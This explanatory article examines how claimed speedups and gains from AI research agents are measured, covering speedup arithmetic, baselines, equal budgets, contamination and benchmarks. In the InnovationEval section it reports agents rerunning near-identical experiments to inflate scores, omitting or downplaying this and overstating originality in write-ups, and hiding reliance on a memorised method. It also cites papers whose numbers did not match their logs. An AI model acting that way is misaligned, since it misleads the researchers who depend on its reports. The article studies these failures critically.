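# Evaluating Claimed Speedups and Performance Gains from AI Research Agents

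## What is claimed when an AI research agent is said to produce a speedup?

An AI research agent is a system, usually a large language model with access to a computer, that proposes changes to code or training methods, tests them and acts on the results with little or no human help. Since 2025, companies and academic groups have credited such agents with faster code, cheaper training and better test scores, and sometimes with matching human researchers. Announcements often include a single number, such as "11%" or "1.9 times faster". These numbers measure different things and need different evidence.

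Companies care about these speedups because cheaper training saves money and because some of them want agents to take over much of the research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives March 2028 as the target date for an automated AI researcher. Outside evaluators and governments care because AI that speeds up AI research could set off an "intelligence explosion" that outruns human control, a scenario that Fortune (2026) describes.

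### The loop

The simplest example is *autoresearch*, which Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026. It has three main files (Karpathy, 2026). The agent edits one, which contains a small language model and its training code, and then trains the model for exactly five minutes on one graphics processor (GPU). A second file, which the agent may not change, measures how well the trained model predicts text. If the score beats the best so far, the agent keeps the edit and builds on it. Otherwise, it discards the edit and tries something else. The human's job is to write the third file, which contains instructions in ordinary English.

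The agent makes an edit, runs the experiment, measures the result, and keeps or discards the change. Each cycle takes five minutes, so the agent gets through about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 in a night. The fixed time limit lets Karpathy compare a bigger model with a smaller one on equal terms. The results also depend on the machine, because a faster GPU fits more training into five minutes.

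According to *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026), Karpathy let an agent run for two days, and it carried out 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a somewhat larger model and reported an 11% speedup in training. The agent was tuning a different and far weaker model, with 630 lines of code, rather than improving itself.

### Some terms

A training run is one execution of the training code from start to finish. The code gives the model a batch of text, adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) to make it better at predicting that text, and repeats. Each adjustment is a step. The loss measures how badly the model predicts, so lower is better, and the validation loss is the loss on text the model did not train on. Autoresearch uses a version of validation loss called bits per byte, which stays comparable when the agent changes how the model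 splits text into pieces.

A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the model's starting values. The same code with another seed ends at a slightly different loss, so a small gain may be due only to chance.

A GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour, so eight GPUs running for two hours use 16 GPU-hours. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks in which the company's agents made about 10,000 runs and used about 14,000 GPU-hours. That is an average of 1.4 GPU-hours per run, and the total is equivalent to about 42 GPUs running continuously for the two weeks.

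A benchmark is a fixed task with a fixed scoring rule, so that people can compare methods. One benchmark often used in this field is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model (124 million parameters) to a validation loss of 3.28. The main track ranks entries by training time on eight GPUs, while the track that the Prime Intellect agents worked on ranks them by how few training steps they need.

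### Ratios, percentages and averages

Suppose a job took 10 hours and now takes 8. The speedup is the old time divided by the new time, 10/8 = 1.25, so the job runs 1.25 times as fast. The time saved is (10 − 8)/10, or 20%. "25% faster" and "20% less time" both correctly describe this change. In general, the fraction of time saved is 1 − 1/speedup.

People often confuse the percentage of time saved with the percentage increase in speed. Karpathy's 11% is a harmless example. His public *Leaderboard* records how long nanochat, the larger project behind autoresearch, needs to train a model that matches GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. The agent's changes cut that time from 2.02 hours to 1.80, which is 11% less time but a speedup of 1.12, or 12% faster. An earlier entry on the same page, from 3.04 hours to 2.91, is labeled "4.3% speed improvement", but 4.3% is the time saved, and the speed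 rose by 4.5%.

The confusion starts to matter with bigger gains. The software developer Simon Willison reported that the chief executive of Shopify, an e-commerce company, had used a variant of autoresearch to find dozens of small optimizations to Liquid, the company's template engine. The headline was "53% faster parse+render". If Liquid now does 53% more work per second, the speedup is 1.53 and the time saved is 35%. If it needs 53% less time, the speedup is 2.13. The phrase fits either reading, and readers need the old and new times to tell which is correct.

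Successive speedups multiply. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, examined the 77 records that people had set on the main track of the NanoGPT speedrun by March 2026. Training time had fallen from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a speedup of 31. Agents deserve little of the credit, since only four of the records name one, each alongside a human. METR sorted the records by where the idea came from. Ideas imported from existing papers and software gave a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas 3.0 and newly invented ones 1.6. The product of these factors is 32, which matches the overall speedup apart from rounding, while their sum, 11.3, is meaningless.

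An average of speedups should be a geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n ratios. If one program now runs twice as fast (a ratio of 2) and another takes twice as long (0.5), the ordinary average is 1.25, an apparent 25% gain. But swapping the labels "old" and "new" also gives 1.25, so each version appears 25% faster than the other. The geometric mean is 1 in both directions. By this measure, the typical record in the speedrun is about 4.6% faster than the one before.

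Taking logarithms has the same effect, because it turns equal ratios into equal differences. In *Who Moved the Frontier?*, Zanolini and Le (2026) calculated how a prize fund for the speedrun would be divided among 91 recorded steps. The first ten steps, made when there were still whole minutes to cut, would receive 85% of the money if it were paid per second saved, but 43% if it were paid by the reduction in the logarithm of the time.

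The geometric mean gives every program equal weight, so someone who spends most of the day waiting for one of them would do better to divide the total old time by the total new time.

### Five different claims

The narrowest claim is that a piece of code runs faster. The speedup is the old running time divided by the new running time, as in the formula above, for the same inputs on the same machine. The Liquid speedup is a claim of this kind. The evidence is fairly easy to produce. It consists of repeated timings of both versions on realistic inputs and a check that the new code still returns the right outputs.

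A claim about training is different, because the new code does not do the same work as the old. It produces another model, which has to be as good. So the formula needs a target:

speedup = cost of reaching the target with the old method / cost of reaching it with the new one

The evidence has to include a target that nobody moved afterwards, runs on several seeds, and a cost in a unit that someone actually pays. That last condition is easy to miss. In Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, a later experiment on the step-counting track, the best agent cut the number of steps from 3,290 to 2,726. That is a speedup of 1.21 in steps. It is no guide to hours, since the track sets no time limit and a cleverer step can be a slower one. (The company also reports the result as 81.7% of the gap closed. This is a third kind of percentage, the share of the distance from the starting point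 to the human record of 2,600 steps.)

A test by the research group Epoch AI shows how much the unit can matter. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper that the agents had not seen. On a generous reading, the best agent's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it also made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% once Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and excluded what the agent had gained by rerunning near-identical experiments.

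Another kind of claim is that a score rises. The gain is the new score minus the old, and people often divide it by the old score to get a percentage. Here too, two kinds of percentage get mixed. Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026), in *AUTOSCIENTISTS*, describe a team of agents that reached an average of the 74.40th percentile on a set of biomedical tasks, compared with the 66.07th for an adapted autoresearch. They report this as +8.33%, which is the difference between the two percentiles. They also report +12.5% on a protein-prediction task, where the correlation between prediction and measurement rose from 0.747 to 0.840. That percentage is the difference, 0.093, divided by the old value. Calculated the same way, the biomedical gain would be 12.6%. To support a claim of this kind, the old and new methods have to be run more than once on the same test, which should not have been used to choose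 the winner.

A speedup claim requires evidence of time saved, not just a better score. Autoresearch's loop establishes only that the loss after five minutes of training is lower. To convert that into time saved, someone has to find out how long the old method would have needed to reach the new loss, or time a full run to a fixed target, as Karpathy did.

The fourth claim compares the agent with a person by dividing human time by agent time for the same task done equally well. This requires timing people on the task. METR hired programmers for this purpose, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. One of its tasks, speeding up a tool for testing stock-trading strategies by writing custom GPU code, takes them about eight hours. The comparison also requires a record of what the agent used, because the result can reverse as the budget grows. In a July study of the speedrun, METR (2026)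 estimated that a human needs roughly 16 hours, or $2,400 of labour, for each 1% of improvement. The better agents beat that rate at first and then ran out of ideas. METR let the runs go beyond $10,000, but no agent was still ahead of the human estimate once spending passed about $3,000.

Some reports claim a speedup of one agent over another, and the unit needs just as much care there. Gao and colleagues write that their team of agents reached a target loss "1.9× faster" than autoresearch. The 1.9 is 65 experiments divided by 34. This is a fair measure of how well the agents chose their experiments, but it doesn't include the hours that passed or how much the agents thought and talked to each other between experiments.

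The broadest claim is that agents speed up a whole research programme. The speedup is the rate of progress with agents divided by the rate without them. The same laboratory can't be observed over the same period both with and without agents, so the evidence has to come from comparing similar researchers with and without the tools, using an agreed measure of progress. Companies can count activity; for example, OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, but adds that overall progress probably won't keep pace with such figures.

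There is a simple reason for the gap, which computer engineers know as Amdahl's law. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays as it was, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Say that half of a researcher's time goes into writing code, and an agent makes that half eight times faster. The researcher as a whole speeds up by 1.78, and even infinitely fast coding could not push this past 2. The same sum applies further down. An agent that doubles the speed of a routine taking up a tenth of a training run has made the run about 5% faster. Both numbers are true, and it is not hard to guess which one ends up in the headline.

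### Gains that shrank before agents arrived

Machine learning had trouble with claims like these well before agents ran the experiments. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, Henderson and colleagues showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018) that random seeds alone could produce an apparent advance. They ran one algorithm ten times with identical settings, split the runs into two groups of five, and got two average curves that looked like two different algorithms. Weak baselines were just as misleading. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom reported in 2018 that a standard language-model design from the 1990s beat several newer ones once they tuned all of them with equal care. One of the newer designs came from architecture search, in which a program looks for better model designs automatically. A year later Li and Talwalkar found that picking designs at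 random did about as well as a leading architecture search method. When autoresearch appeared, Kahn reports, some critics said that Karpathy had merely rediscovered part of AutoML, the family of automatic tuning methods that includes architecture search. Karpathy answered that the old architecture search was "totally useless by comparison" with a language model that writes arbitrary code and learns from its earlier experiments. He may well be right, but the problems in 2018 and 2019 were mostly in the comparisons, and a better search method doesn't fix a weak baseline.

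## What should an agent's result be compared with?

The size of a gain depends on the baseline it is measured against, and whoever reports the gain usually chooses the baseline. The baseline could be the code the agent started from, a well-tuned standard method, a simple search given the same amount of compute, the best public human result, or a human result the agent has never seen. An agent can easily beat its starting code and still do worse than all the other baselines.

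### Starting code, tuned methods and records

The starting code is the most convenient baseline because the agent has to measure it anyway. Beating it shows that the agent's changes helped that code. But the changes may be neither new nor hard to find, since the starting code may lack techniques that specialists already use.

The LessWrong post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a task where the goal is to train a program to recognise small pictures with 94% accuracy, as quickly as possible on one GPU. The best public code, from the company Hiverge, takes 1.98 seconds. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not improve on it, so the testers gave those two models an older program that takes 2.59 seconds. An agent that started from the older program and only matched Hiverge's time could report a speedup of 1.31, or 24% less time, even though its program would be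 no faster than the best public code.

A harder test is to compare the agent's result with a well-tuned standard method. This is the best ordinary method, with its settings, such as the size of each training step, adjusted as carefully as the new method's. Beating it shows that the gain does not come from settings that nobody had adjusted. This matters more with agents than it did with people, because an agent can try a hundred settings in a night. If the agent's version has had 700 experiments and the old method none, the difference may come mostly from the extra experiments. For the same reason, new optimizers (the rules by which training code adjusts a model) can look good beside an old one that nobody retuned for the model's size, and new GPU code can look fast beside a slow reference version.

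Beating the human record shows that the agent has gone beyond what people had published. How impressive that is depends on how hard people had tried. The testers in the LessWrong post say that people had put some effort into the image-recognition record but had not pushed it very hard, whereas the NanoGPT speedrun had accumulated 77 records by March 2026. Unlike with the other baselines, an agent may be able to look up how a record was set, because people publish their methods.

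### Simple search with the same computing

A baseline usually gets one try while the agent gets many, and more tries raise the best score even if the agent learns nothing between them. Evaluators can check for this by giving a simpler method the same number of tries.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, made this comparison for agents that improve other agents. A harness is the software around a language model: its prompts, tools and memory, and the code that controls the order of work. In harness evolution, an agent studies failed attempts, rewrites the harness, tests the new version and repeats. According to Wang and colleagues, earlier studies had not compared harness evolution with simple search at an equal budget, and had reported final scores on the same tasks that guided the rewriting.

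The test used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, each with automatic tests of the result. Every method began with the same bare harness and had a budget of five attempts per task. These are the average percentages of tasks solved by three models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini:

| Method | Without access to the tests | With access, any of five attempts counts |
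|---|---|---|
| Original harness, a single attempt | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Original harness, five independent attempts | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Original harness, each attempt revises the last | 69.3 | 87.1 |
| Harness evolved across all tasks | 67.4 | 79.0 |
| Harness rewritten for each task | 71.8 | 85.6 |

The score rose from 67.6% to 79.0% with harness evolution, but most of the gain came from trying five times. A single attempt with the evolved harness solved 69.7% of the tasks, 2.1 points more than with the original, or about two tasks out of 89. Five plain attempts with the original harness did better than 79.0%, and letting the model revise its previous answer did better still.

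Wang and colleagues also evolved the harness on 45 of the tasks, used ten more to choose the best version, and tested it on the remaining 34. The original and evolved harnesses both averaged 63.2%.

This is good evidence that the usual comparison makes harness evolution look better than it is, and weaker evidence that evolution doesn't work. Wang and colleagues tested one evolution method for only five rounds, on 34 tasks, so each task changes the score by about three points. They also found that rewriting the harness during each game helped on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. With equal budgets of 2,000 actions, it raised Claude Opus 4.8's average score from 43.3 to 77.5, and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 21.1 to 38.2. In five longer strategy and dungeon games, with 12 hours for each method, the gains were 13% for Opus 4.8 and 8.5% for GPT-5.4.

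Wang and colleagues report an 80% improvement on the puzzles, but that number depends on the baseline. They used VISTA, a fixed harness that other researchers had built for these games, with its memory features switched off. With memory on, VISTA scored 59.3 and 25.9, which reduces the gains to 31% and 47%. Both comparisons are legitimate because VISTA's memory is already a limited kind of self-revision. The 80% measures the gain from letting the agent revise its harness at all, while the smaller numbers measure the gain from letting it revise more than its memory.

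A second equal-budget test, in *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* (2026), was effectively a tie. An evolved harness solved 65.7% of a set of text-based household tasks, compared with 64.2% for the original. Their results differed on only four tasks, three of which only the evolved harness solved.

### The share of the human gain

When a human result exists, it can serve as a yardstick for the agent's gain:

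normalised gain = (agent − baseline) / (human result − baseline)

A value of 0 means that the agent matched the baseline, and 1 means that it matched the human result. The value is negative if the agent did worse than the baseline, and greater than 1 if it beat the human result. The formula also works when lower is better, as with training steps, because both differences change sign. Prime Intellect's "81.7% of the gap closed" is a normalised gain: (2,726 − 3,290) / (2,600 − 3,290) = 0.817.

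The formula uses a baseline and a human record, and either can be wrong. The speedrun's leaderboard had accepted the baseline at 3,250 steps, but it passes only at 3,290 under Prime Intellect's verification rule, which the agents also had to satisfy. The human record of 2,600 steps was a claim in an open submission to the speedrun, judged by the speedrun's rule. If it also needed 40 more steps to pass Prime Intellect's rule, the human result would be 2,640 and the agent's share would rise from 82% to 87%.

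The later part of a gap can be harder to close than the first. The best agent, which ran on Claude Fable 5, closed 41% of the gap in 24 hours, reaching 3,010 steps, but took more than a week to close the next 41%. An agent can also close much of the gap without a new idea. Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any of its 153 runs, and the changes that worked all resembled ones in published papers.

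The fraction becomes unreliable when the human gain is small. Suppose a human method beats the baseline by two points, and scores vary by about a point from run to run. An agent that improved nothing could then easily appear to have achieved half the human gain.

Several benchmarks use this kind of scale. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MLRC-Bench* reports progress on research-competition tasks relative to the top human solution. *ResearchGym* (2026) takes recent papers, removes each paper's new method, and keeps the data, the scoring code and the older methods it was compared with. The older methods set the lower reference point, and the paper's result sets a "soft upper bound", because an agent can beat it. An agent built on GPT-5 (2025) had up to 24 hours on one GPU for each run. It beat the older methods in one of 15 runs, so its normalised gain was zero or less in the other 14.

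Once agents beat the human result, it may be more useful to measure how much computing they need to match it. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measures how much computing a model's experiments need to reach a human expert's score. A model that needs half as much has a compute multiplier of 2. The model only designs experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed second agent writes the code, so the test doesn't measure coding ability. Sherburn recruited 24 experts for eight tasks, with at least two per task, and used the best human attempt on each. This standard is harder to meet than the average expert's score, but easier than the best of ten attempts would have been.

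The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, achieved a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it is probably ahead of the experts, but by how much is very uncertain. The choice of unit affects the trend even more. Sherburn found that frontier models' compute multipliers had doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, much faster than before. Their final normalised scores doubled every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. The two trends can differ because late progress on a task is slow, so a slightly better final score can correspond to a large saving in the computing needed to reach it.

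### InnovationEval: a human result the agent has not seen

Epoch AI's InnovationEval, which Owen and Bye describe, compares an agent's result with a recent human discovery that the agent can't look up, the most demanding baseline on the list. The discovery was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique for the later stages of training in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Owen and Bye gave 3,000 GPU-hours each to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, cut them off from the internet, and asked them to develop a new training technique that beat a strong existing method. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Each agent had to find an idea, write the code, run the experiments and decide what to do next.

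Fable 5's technique brought no improvement, so its normalised gain was zero at best. Sol improved on the baseline, apparently by reusing older methods it had access to. This is the method whose share of the human gain fell from 35% to 15% on closer inspection.

Suppose the baseline scores 50 and SDPO scores 60. Then 35% means that the agent's method scored 53.5, and 15% means it scored 51.5. The second figure is lower partly because Sol's method trains more slowly. Comparing final scores gave it extra time, and a method that needs more time to reach a higher score may be no better than the old one run for longer.

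The other reason is luck, which Owen and Bye removed from the score. When they struggled to make progress, both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would eventually produce a better score. According to Owen and Bye, the transcripts show that both models knew the repeats would make their results look better than they were. Fable 5 wrote that it was repeating runs "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (a checkpoint is a saved copy of a model during training). In its final write-up, it mentioned the repeats only in passing and only for some of the measurements. Sol did not mention them in its write-up. Both also presented their methods as more original than they were. Anyone who read only the write-ups would have come away with a different result from Owen and Bye's.

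The 15% figure comes from comparing two agents with one human paper, SDPO, which was chosen afterwards because it had succeeded. Researchers try many ideas that fail, and a human team with the same brief and the same 3,000 GPU-hours might well have found nothing comparable, but nobody ran that test. The result is solid evidence that these agents did not produce a discovery of SDPO's size on this occasion, but much weaker evidence that they are 15% as good as a human researcher.

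### When the model remembers the answer

A language model learns from a large part of the public internet, including research papers. A model that "rediscovers" a paper's method may be remembering it if the paper was in the model's training data, a problem researchers call contamination.

Contamination weakens claims about an agent's ability to make new discoveries more than claims about its practical value. If an agent makes a company's training run cheaper by recalling an obscure paper, the company still saves the money. But the result is poor evidence that the agent can find things nobody has found, and most forecasts of automated research depend on that ability.

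Between the design of InnovationEval's task and the publication of its results, companies released newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. These models showed signs of having memorised the paper's details. Owen and Bye tested them anyway, as a separate question. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of all by building on a partial reconstruction of SDPO. It never mentioned SDPO in its account of the work, although it had searched the starting code for that name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several bad experiments. It then presented another change as its main innovation, though that change contributed little to its score.

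Owen and Bye also gave the older Fable 5 the text of the paper. No model matched the original SDPO result, whether it remembered the paper or was given it. Since the models fell short even when they knew the method, at least part of the difficulty was in carrying out the idea rather than coming up with it.

Testers can look for contamination, but the signs are ambiguous. The LessWrong post *can frontier models autocomplete safety research* describes a probe that checks how many of a paper's authors a model can name, repeated four times for each model and paper. For one of the four papers, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 each named up to four of the five authors, but they could have guessed, because many of the same people had written a well-known earlier paper. For another paper, all seven models named none of the six authors. This is some evidence against contamination, though a model might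 remember a method without remembering who invented it.

Keeping the answer away from the model is safer. Cutting off the internet, as Owen and Bye and Prime Intellect did, stops an agent from looking up the answer but doesn't erase what it learned in training. Choosing recent papers works until the next generation of models is trained on them, and ResearchGym's papers from 2025 are probably too old by now. Keeping tasks private, as Sherburn does with TasteVal, works for longer, but outsiders can't inspect them. Another option is to use unpublished research.

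### When there is no score

All these comparisons need a number, but much research doesn't produce one, or produces it only after someone has decided what to measure. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for such cases called shadow evaluation. An agent gets the main question of an unpublished paper, and the people who wrote the paper grade what the agent produces.

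One evaluation used two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. One paper was about controlling the personality traits of language models, and the other was about detecting when data no longer fit the assumptions of a certain kind of model. Those researchers wrote out the questions without hinting at promising approaches, and helped set budgets that they thought would be enough for a substantial answer. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 then had six days for each question, including a one-day extension, with $3,000 for model usage, separate credit for GPUs, and web access. Its goal was to write a paper good enough for a top conference.

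The authors graded the results on the conference's scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), giving the personality paper a 2 and the data paper a 1. The graders thought the experiments were badly chosen, the conclusions were unsupported and the writing was very hard to follow. David Africa, who graded the personality paper, thought the results were "clearly a result of post hoc choices". Before the experiment, 12 of the project's collaborators had estimated the chance of at least a weak accept, and their median estimate was 30%.

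The details are more informative than the grades. The agents did all the engineering. They repaired broken GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Their first hypotheses resembled the authors' early ideas, but the agents tested these hypotheses on small or artificial data, dropped them quickly and settled for narrow negative findings. The agent working on the personality question planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, even though their drafts kept failing their own automated reviews.

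Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. The agents tended to abandon attractive claims when the evidence went against them, which is nearly the opposite of what Owen and Bye saw. This may be because InnovationEval had a score that agents could inflate and the shadow evaluation did not, but this is a guess based on very few runs.

The most common objection concerns the scaffold (often also called the harness), the instructions and software that organise the agent's work. Cong Lu, a co-creator of the AI Scientist, an earlier paper-writing system, thought that the team had given its agent too few guardrails and that a more restrictive scaffold would easily fix some of the failures. His comments appear in Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese translation of a news story in *Nature*. A reader of the team's own essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, suggested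 that keeping track of time and deciding when work is good enough may depend as much on the scaffold as on the model.

Kirgis and colleagues had anticipated this. After some trial runs, they had asked Fable 5 to improve the original scaffold, with little success. They also repeated the data question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's agent software for its own models. It failed in many of the same ways, except that it spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days. A fault in one scaffold therefore probably doesn't explain the result. The Codex run doesn't answer Lu, who was asking for a specialised scaffold, because Codex is also a general-purpose tool. Until somebody repeats the test with a scaffold built for research, the grades apply only to these models in these scaffolds.

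The graders are another weak point. They knew an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers, so they may have preferred their own approach. The core team also says it is sceptical of runaway self-improvement by AI. It published the reviews, along with logs and code, so that others could check them. The grades were 1 and 2 out of 6, low enough that some bias would not change the verdict, but a 3 or a 4 would have been much harder to interpret.

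The experiment also didn't include a human working with the same six days and budget. The original research took months and used far more computing. The agents therefore failed to match a finished human project, and how they compare with a person who has a week is an open question. RE-Bench is closer to that comparison because agents and human experts work on the same problems under time limits, but its tasks all have scores.

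### Peer review as the test

Some developers have sent AI-written papers to conferences instead, where reviewers judge them without knowing who wrote them. This removes the bias against AI, and acceptance by a conference is easy for outsiders to understand. The AI Scientist-v2, a later version of the system Lu helped create, produced three papers for a workshop at ICLR 2025, another large machine-learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the system's developers withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. In the same year, the main ACL conference on language research accepted a paper by Zochi, a system from the company Intology. Humans helped prepare the manuscript.

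Kirgis and colleagues give several reasons to doubt peer-review acceptance as evidence. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected by a second committee. Reviewers have a few hours per paper, may know little about its exact subject, and don't have to check every technical detail. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the acceptances. If each paper had a 10% chance of acceptance, 20 submissions would give an 88% chance of at least one acceptance. The AI Scientist-v2's result is easier to interpret because the number of submissions is public.

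Submitting 20 papers is no longer much of an obstacle. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three agents write 117 papers in 13 areas of computer science, for about $9 each. They first scored the papers with an automated reviewer that reads only the manuscript. Papers from Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 5.45 on a ten-point scale, almost the same as the 5.42 the reviewer gave a typical human submission to ICLR 2025.

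The automated reviewer was poor at distinguishing accepted papers from rejected ones. On 200 human papers, it scored the accepted ones only 0.25 points higher, whereas human reviewers had scored them 1.52 points higher. Zhang and colleagues then used AI reviewers that also had access to the code and experiment logs, and the average score of every agent's papers fell by 0.42 to 0.86 points.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the numbers in each paper with the files its experiments had produced. The two disagreed in 5% of the papers by Codex, 31% of those by Claude Code and 77% of those by Kimi Code. A reviewer who sees only the manuscript can't catch these mismatches. They concluded that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference.

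## What is an equal budget for an agent and a human researcher?

Two agents with the same budget can use it very differently, as they did in the shadow evaluation. Matching an agent's budget to a person's is harder, because they use different resources.

Elapsed time, or wall-clock time, includes nights and waiting, while working time leaves out the nights. Giving both the same elapsed time favours agents, which work around the clock and can run in parallel. In two days, a researcher works for about 16 hours, one agent works for 48, and five agents in parallel work a total of 240. Any hours a person spends writing the agent's instructions, restarting it or checking its results also belong in the agent's budget.

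GPU-hours measure how much each side can experiment. When one training run takes a day, thinking quickly saves little time, and the result may depend on how many GPU-hours each side gets. Tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes, measure how much work the model itself has done, but they have no human counterpart. Money puts wages, tokens and GPUs on one scale, but prices change. If a company halves the price of its model, the agent's research costs less without getting any better.

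The number of attempts is easy to overlook. It counts how often each side can submit something, see the score and try again.

### Five agents against 28 researchers

A study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, shows how much the choice of unit matters. The task was to design a training recipe that reduces one kind of bad behaviour, such as deception or sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), in a small language model. Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score each recipe closed. They took the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, so a recipe had to improve the model on every benchmark to score above zero. They also rejected recipes that made the model clearly worse at general knowledge, maths or following instructions.

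On the human side, 28 AI safety researchers submitted 30 proposals covering seven kinds of bad behaviour. They had up to eight hours per proposal to describe a training method and its data in a web form. They could use AI assistants to search for papers and write up the idea, but the idea had to be their own. Chen and colleagues then implemented each proposal and trained the model with three seeds. The researchers could not revise a proposal after seeing how it did.

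The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked in teams of five for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a recipe, trained the model for about half an hour on one GPU, received a score and tried again. The five could read each other's results and code. They tried between 44 and 221 recipes for each behaviour.

The best agent recipe beat the best human proposal on all seven behaviours, after 6.4 hours on average. But on three of the seven, no human proposal both passed the capability check and scored above zero, so there was no valid human score to beat. On the other four, the agents needed 8.6 hours on average.

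The table shows roughly what each side had used by then on those four behaviours. It assumes that the agents tried about 150 recipes at a steady pace over 48 hours. It also uses the study's labour costs of $150 an hour for a researcher and about $4 an hour in model fees for an agent.

| Unit | Best human proposal | Five agents, when they overtook it | Who used less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to 8 hours | 8.6 hours | Human |
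| Working time | up to 8 hours | 43 agent-hours | Human |
| Recipes scored | 1 | about 27 | Human |
| GPU time for training | about 1.5 hours | about 13 hours | Human |
| Cost of labour | up to $1,200 | about $170 | Agents |

The human wins under every unit of budget except money, where the agents win by a factor of seven. Including GPU costs would not change that unless a GPU cost nearly $90 an hour.

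Even this table understates the resources both sides used. It counts only the best human proposal for each behaviour, chosen from a little over four on average. Counting all of them brings the human total to about 34 hours and $5,100, which makes the working times nearly equal and the agents 30 times cheaper. The agents' time excludes a literature survey that four other agents did beforehand, whereas the researchers had to fit their reading into the eight hours.

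### Ideas without experiments

The difference in attempts probably explains more of the result than the difference in hours. A single trial run could have shown a researcher that a recipe damaged the model's other abilities. The agents' recipes did such damage too, but the agents found out and tried something else. The best human proposal on deception described its settings as "starting values to tune", but its researcher never got to tune them. The agents' winning recipe used the same core idea of training the model to give the same honest answer with or without pressure.

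Chen and colleagues ran another experiment that helps separate the effect of the starting idea from the effect of the number of attempts. They started 30 agent runs from the human proposals and let 30 others choose their own direction. The two groups performed about equally well, which suggests that human ideas are no worse a starting point than the agents' own when both get the same number of trials. However, the agents were free to abandon the human ideas, which makes the result harder to interpret. In a related test on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), teams that started from five different human ideas lost their extra variety within about 20 recipes.

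The size of the agents' lead also depends on what one averages. In its summary of the study, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for six human researchers. The 85% is the average of the best recipe from each of several runs, while the 20% is the average of all six human proposals. When Anthropic compares best with best, it puts the agents only 20% ahead. The best human proposal therefore closed between 62% and 71% of the gap, depending on how one reads that percentage.

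Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a direct comparison and that taking the best of about 150 noisy scores inflates the agents' result. They see the result as evidence for a division of labour in which agents find promising methods and humans refine them. The study supports the narrower claim that a team of agents with a GPU and a scoring tool can cheaply beat untested proposals from experienced people.

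To find out whether agents or human researchers are better at research, an evaluator could give the humans several days with GPUs and the scoring tool the agents used. The evaluator could also judge each agent by its first recipe, written before it has seen any scores. This second test would take little extra work because the runs already contain those recipes.

### RE-Bench

*RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from METR, let both agents and humans run experiments. It includes 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 human experts in seven "environments", which are self-contained research problems with starting code, computing resources and a scoring rule. The goal in some is to make code run faster, and in others to lower a model's loss or raise the win rate of its answers against another model's.

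In *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast recorded in December 2024, METR's Neev Parikh said METR wanted problems on which people could make some progress quickly but still have room to improve after eight hours. The problems also had to be affordable to run, and none of the seven requires more than six GPUs.

Each RE-Bench environment measures something different, such as runtime or loss, so the scores need a common scale. The benchmark uses the normalised gain, with the starting solution as the baseline and a strong reference solution in place of the human record. Of the human attempts, 82% scored above zero and 24% matched or beat the reference.

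METR gave agents and humans equal time mainly because that was simplest. Parikh said a budget in dollars would ideally let METR vary spending on labour and computing separately, since the best mix differs between the two groups. Testing many mixes would have required many more human attempts.

Under the best-of-k rule, evaluators divide a total time budget T into k independent attempts of length t, so that T = k × t, and count only the best result. An eight-hour budget allows one attempt of eight hours, four of two hours, or 16 of half an hour. How they divide the budget matters because an agent that gets stuck may do better by starting again. If a half-hour attempt has a 10% chance of finding a good solution, 16 attempts have an 81% chance of finding at least one.

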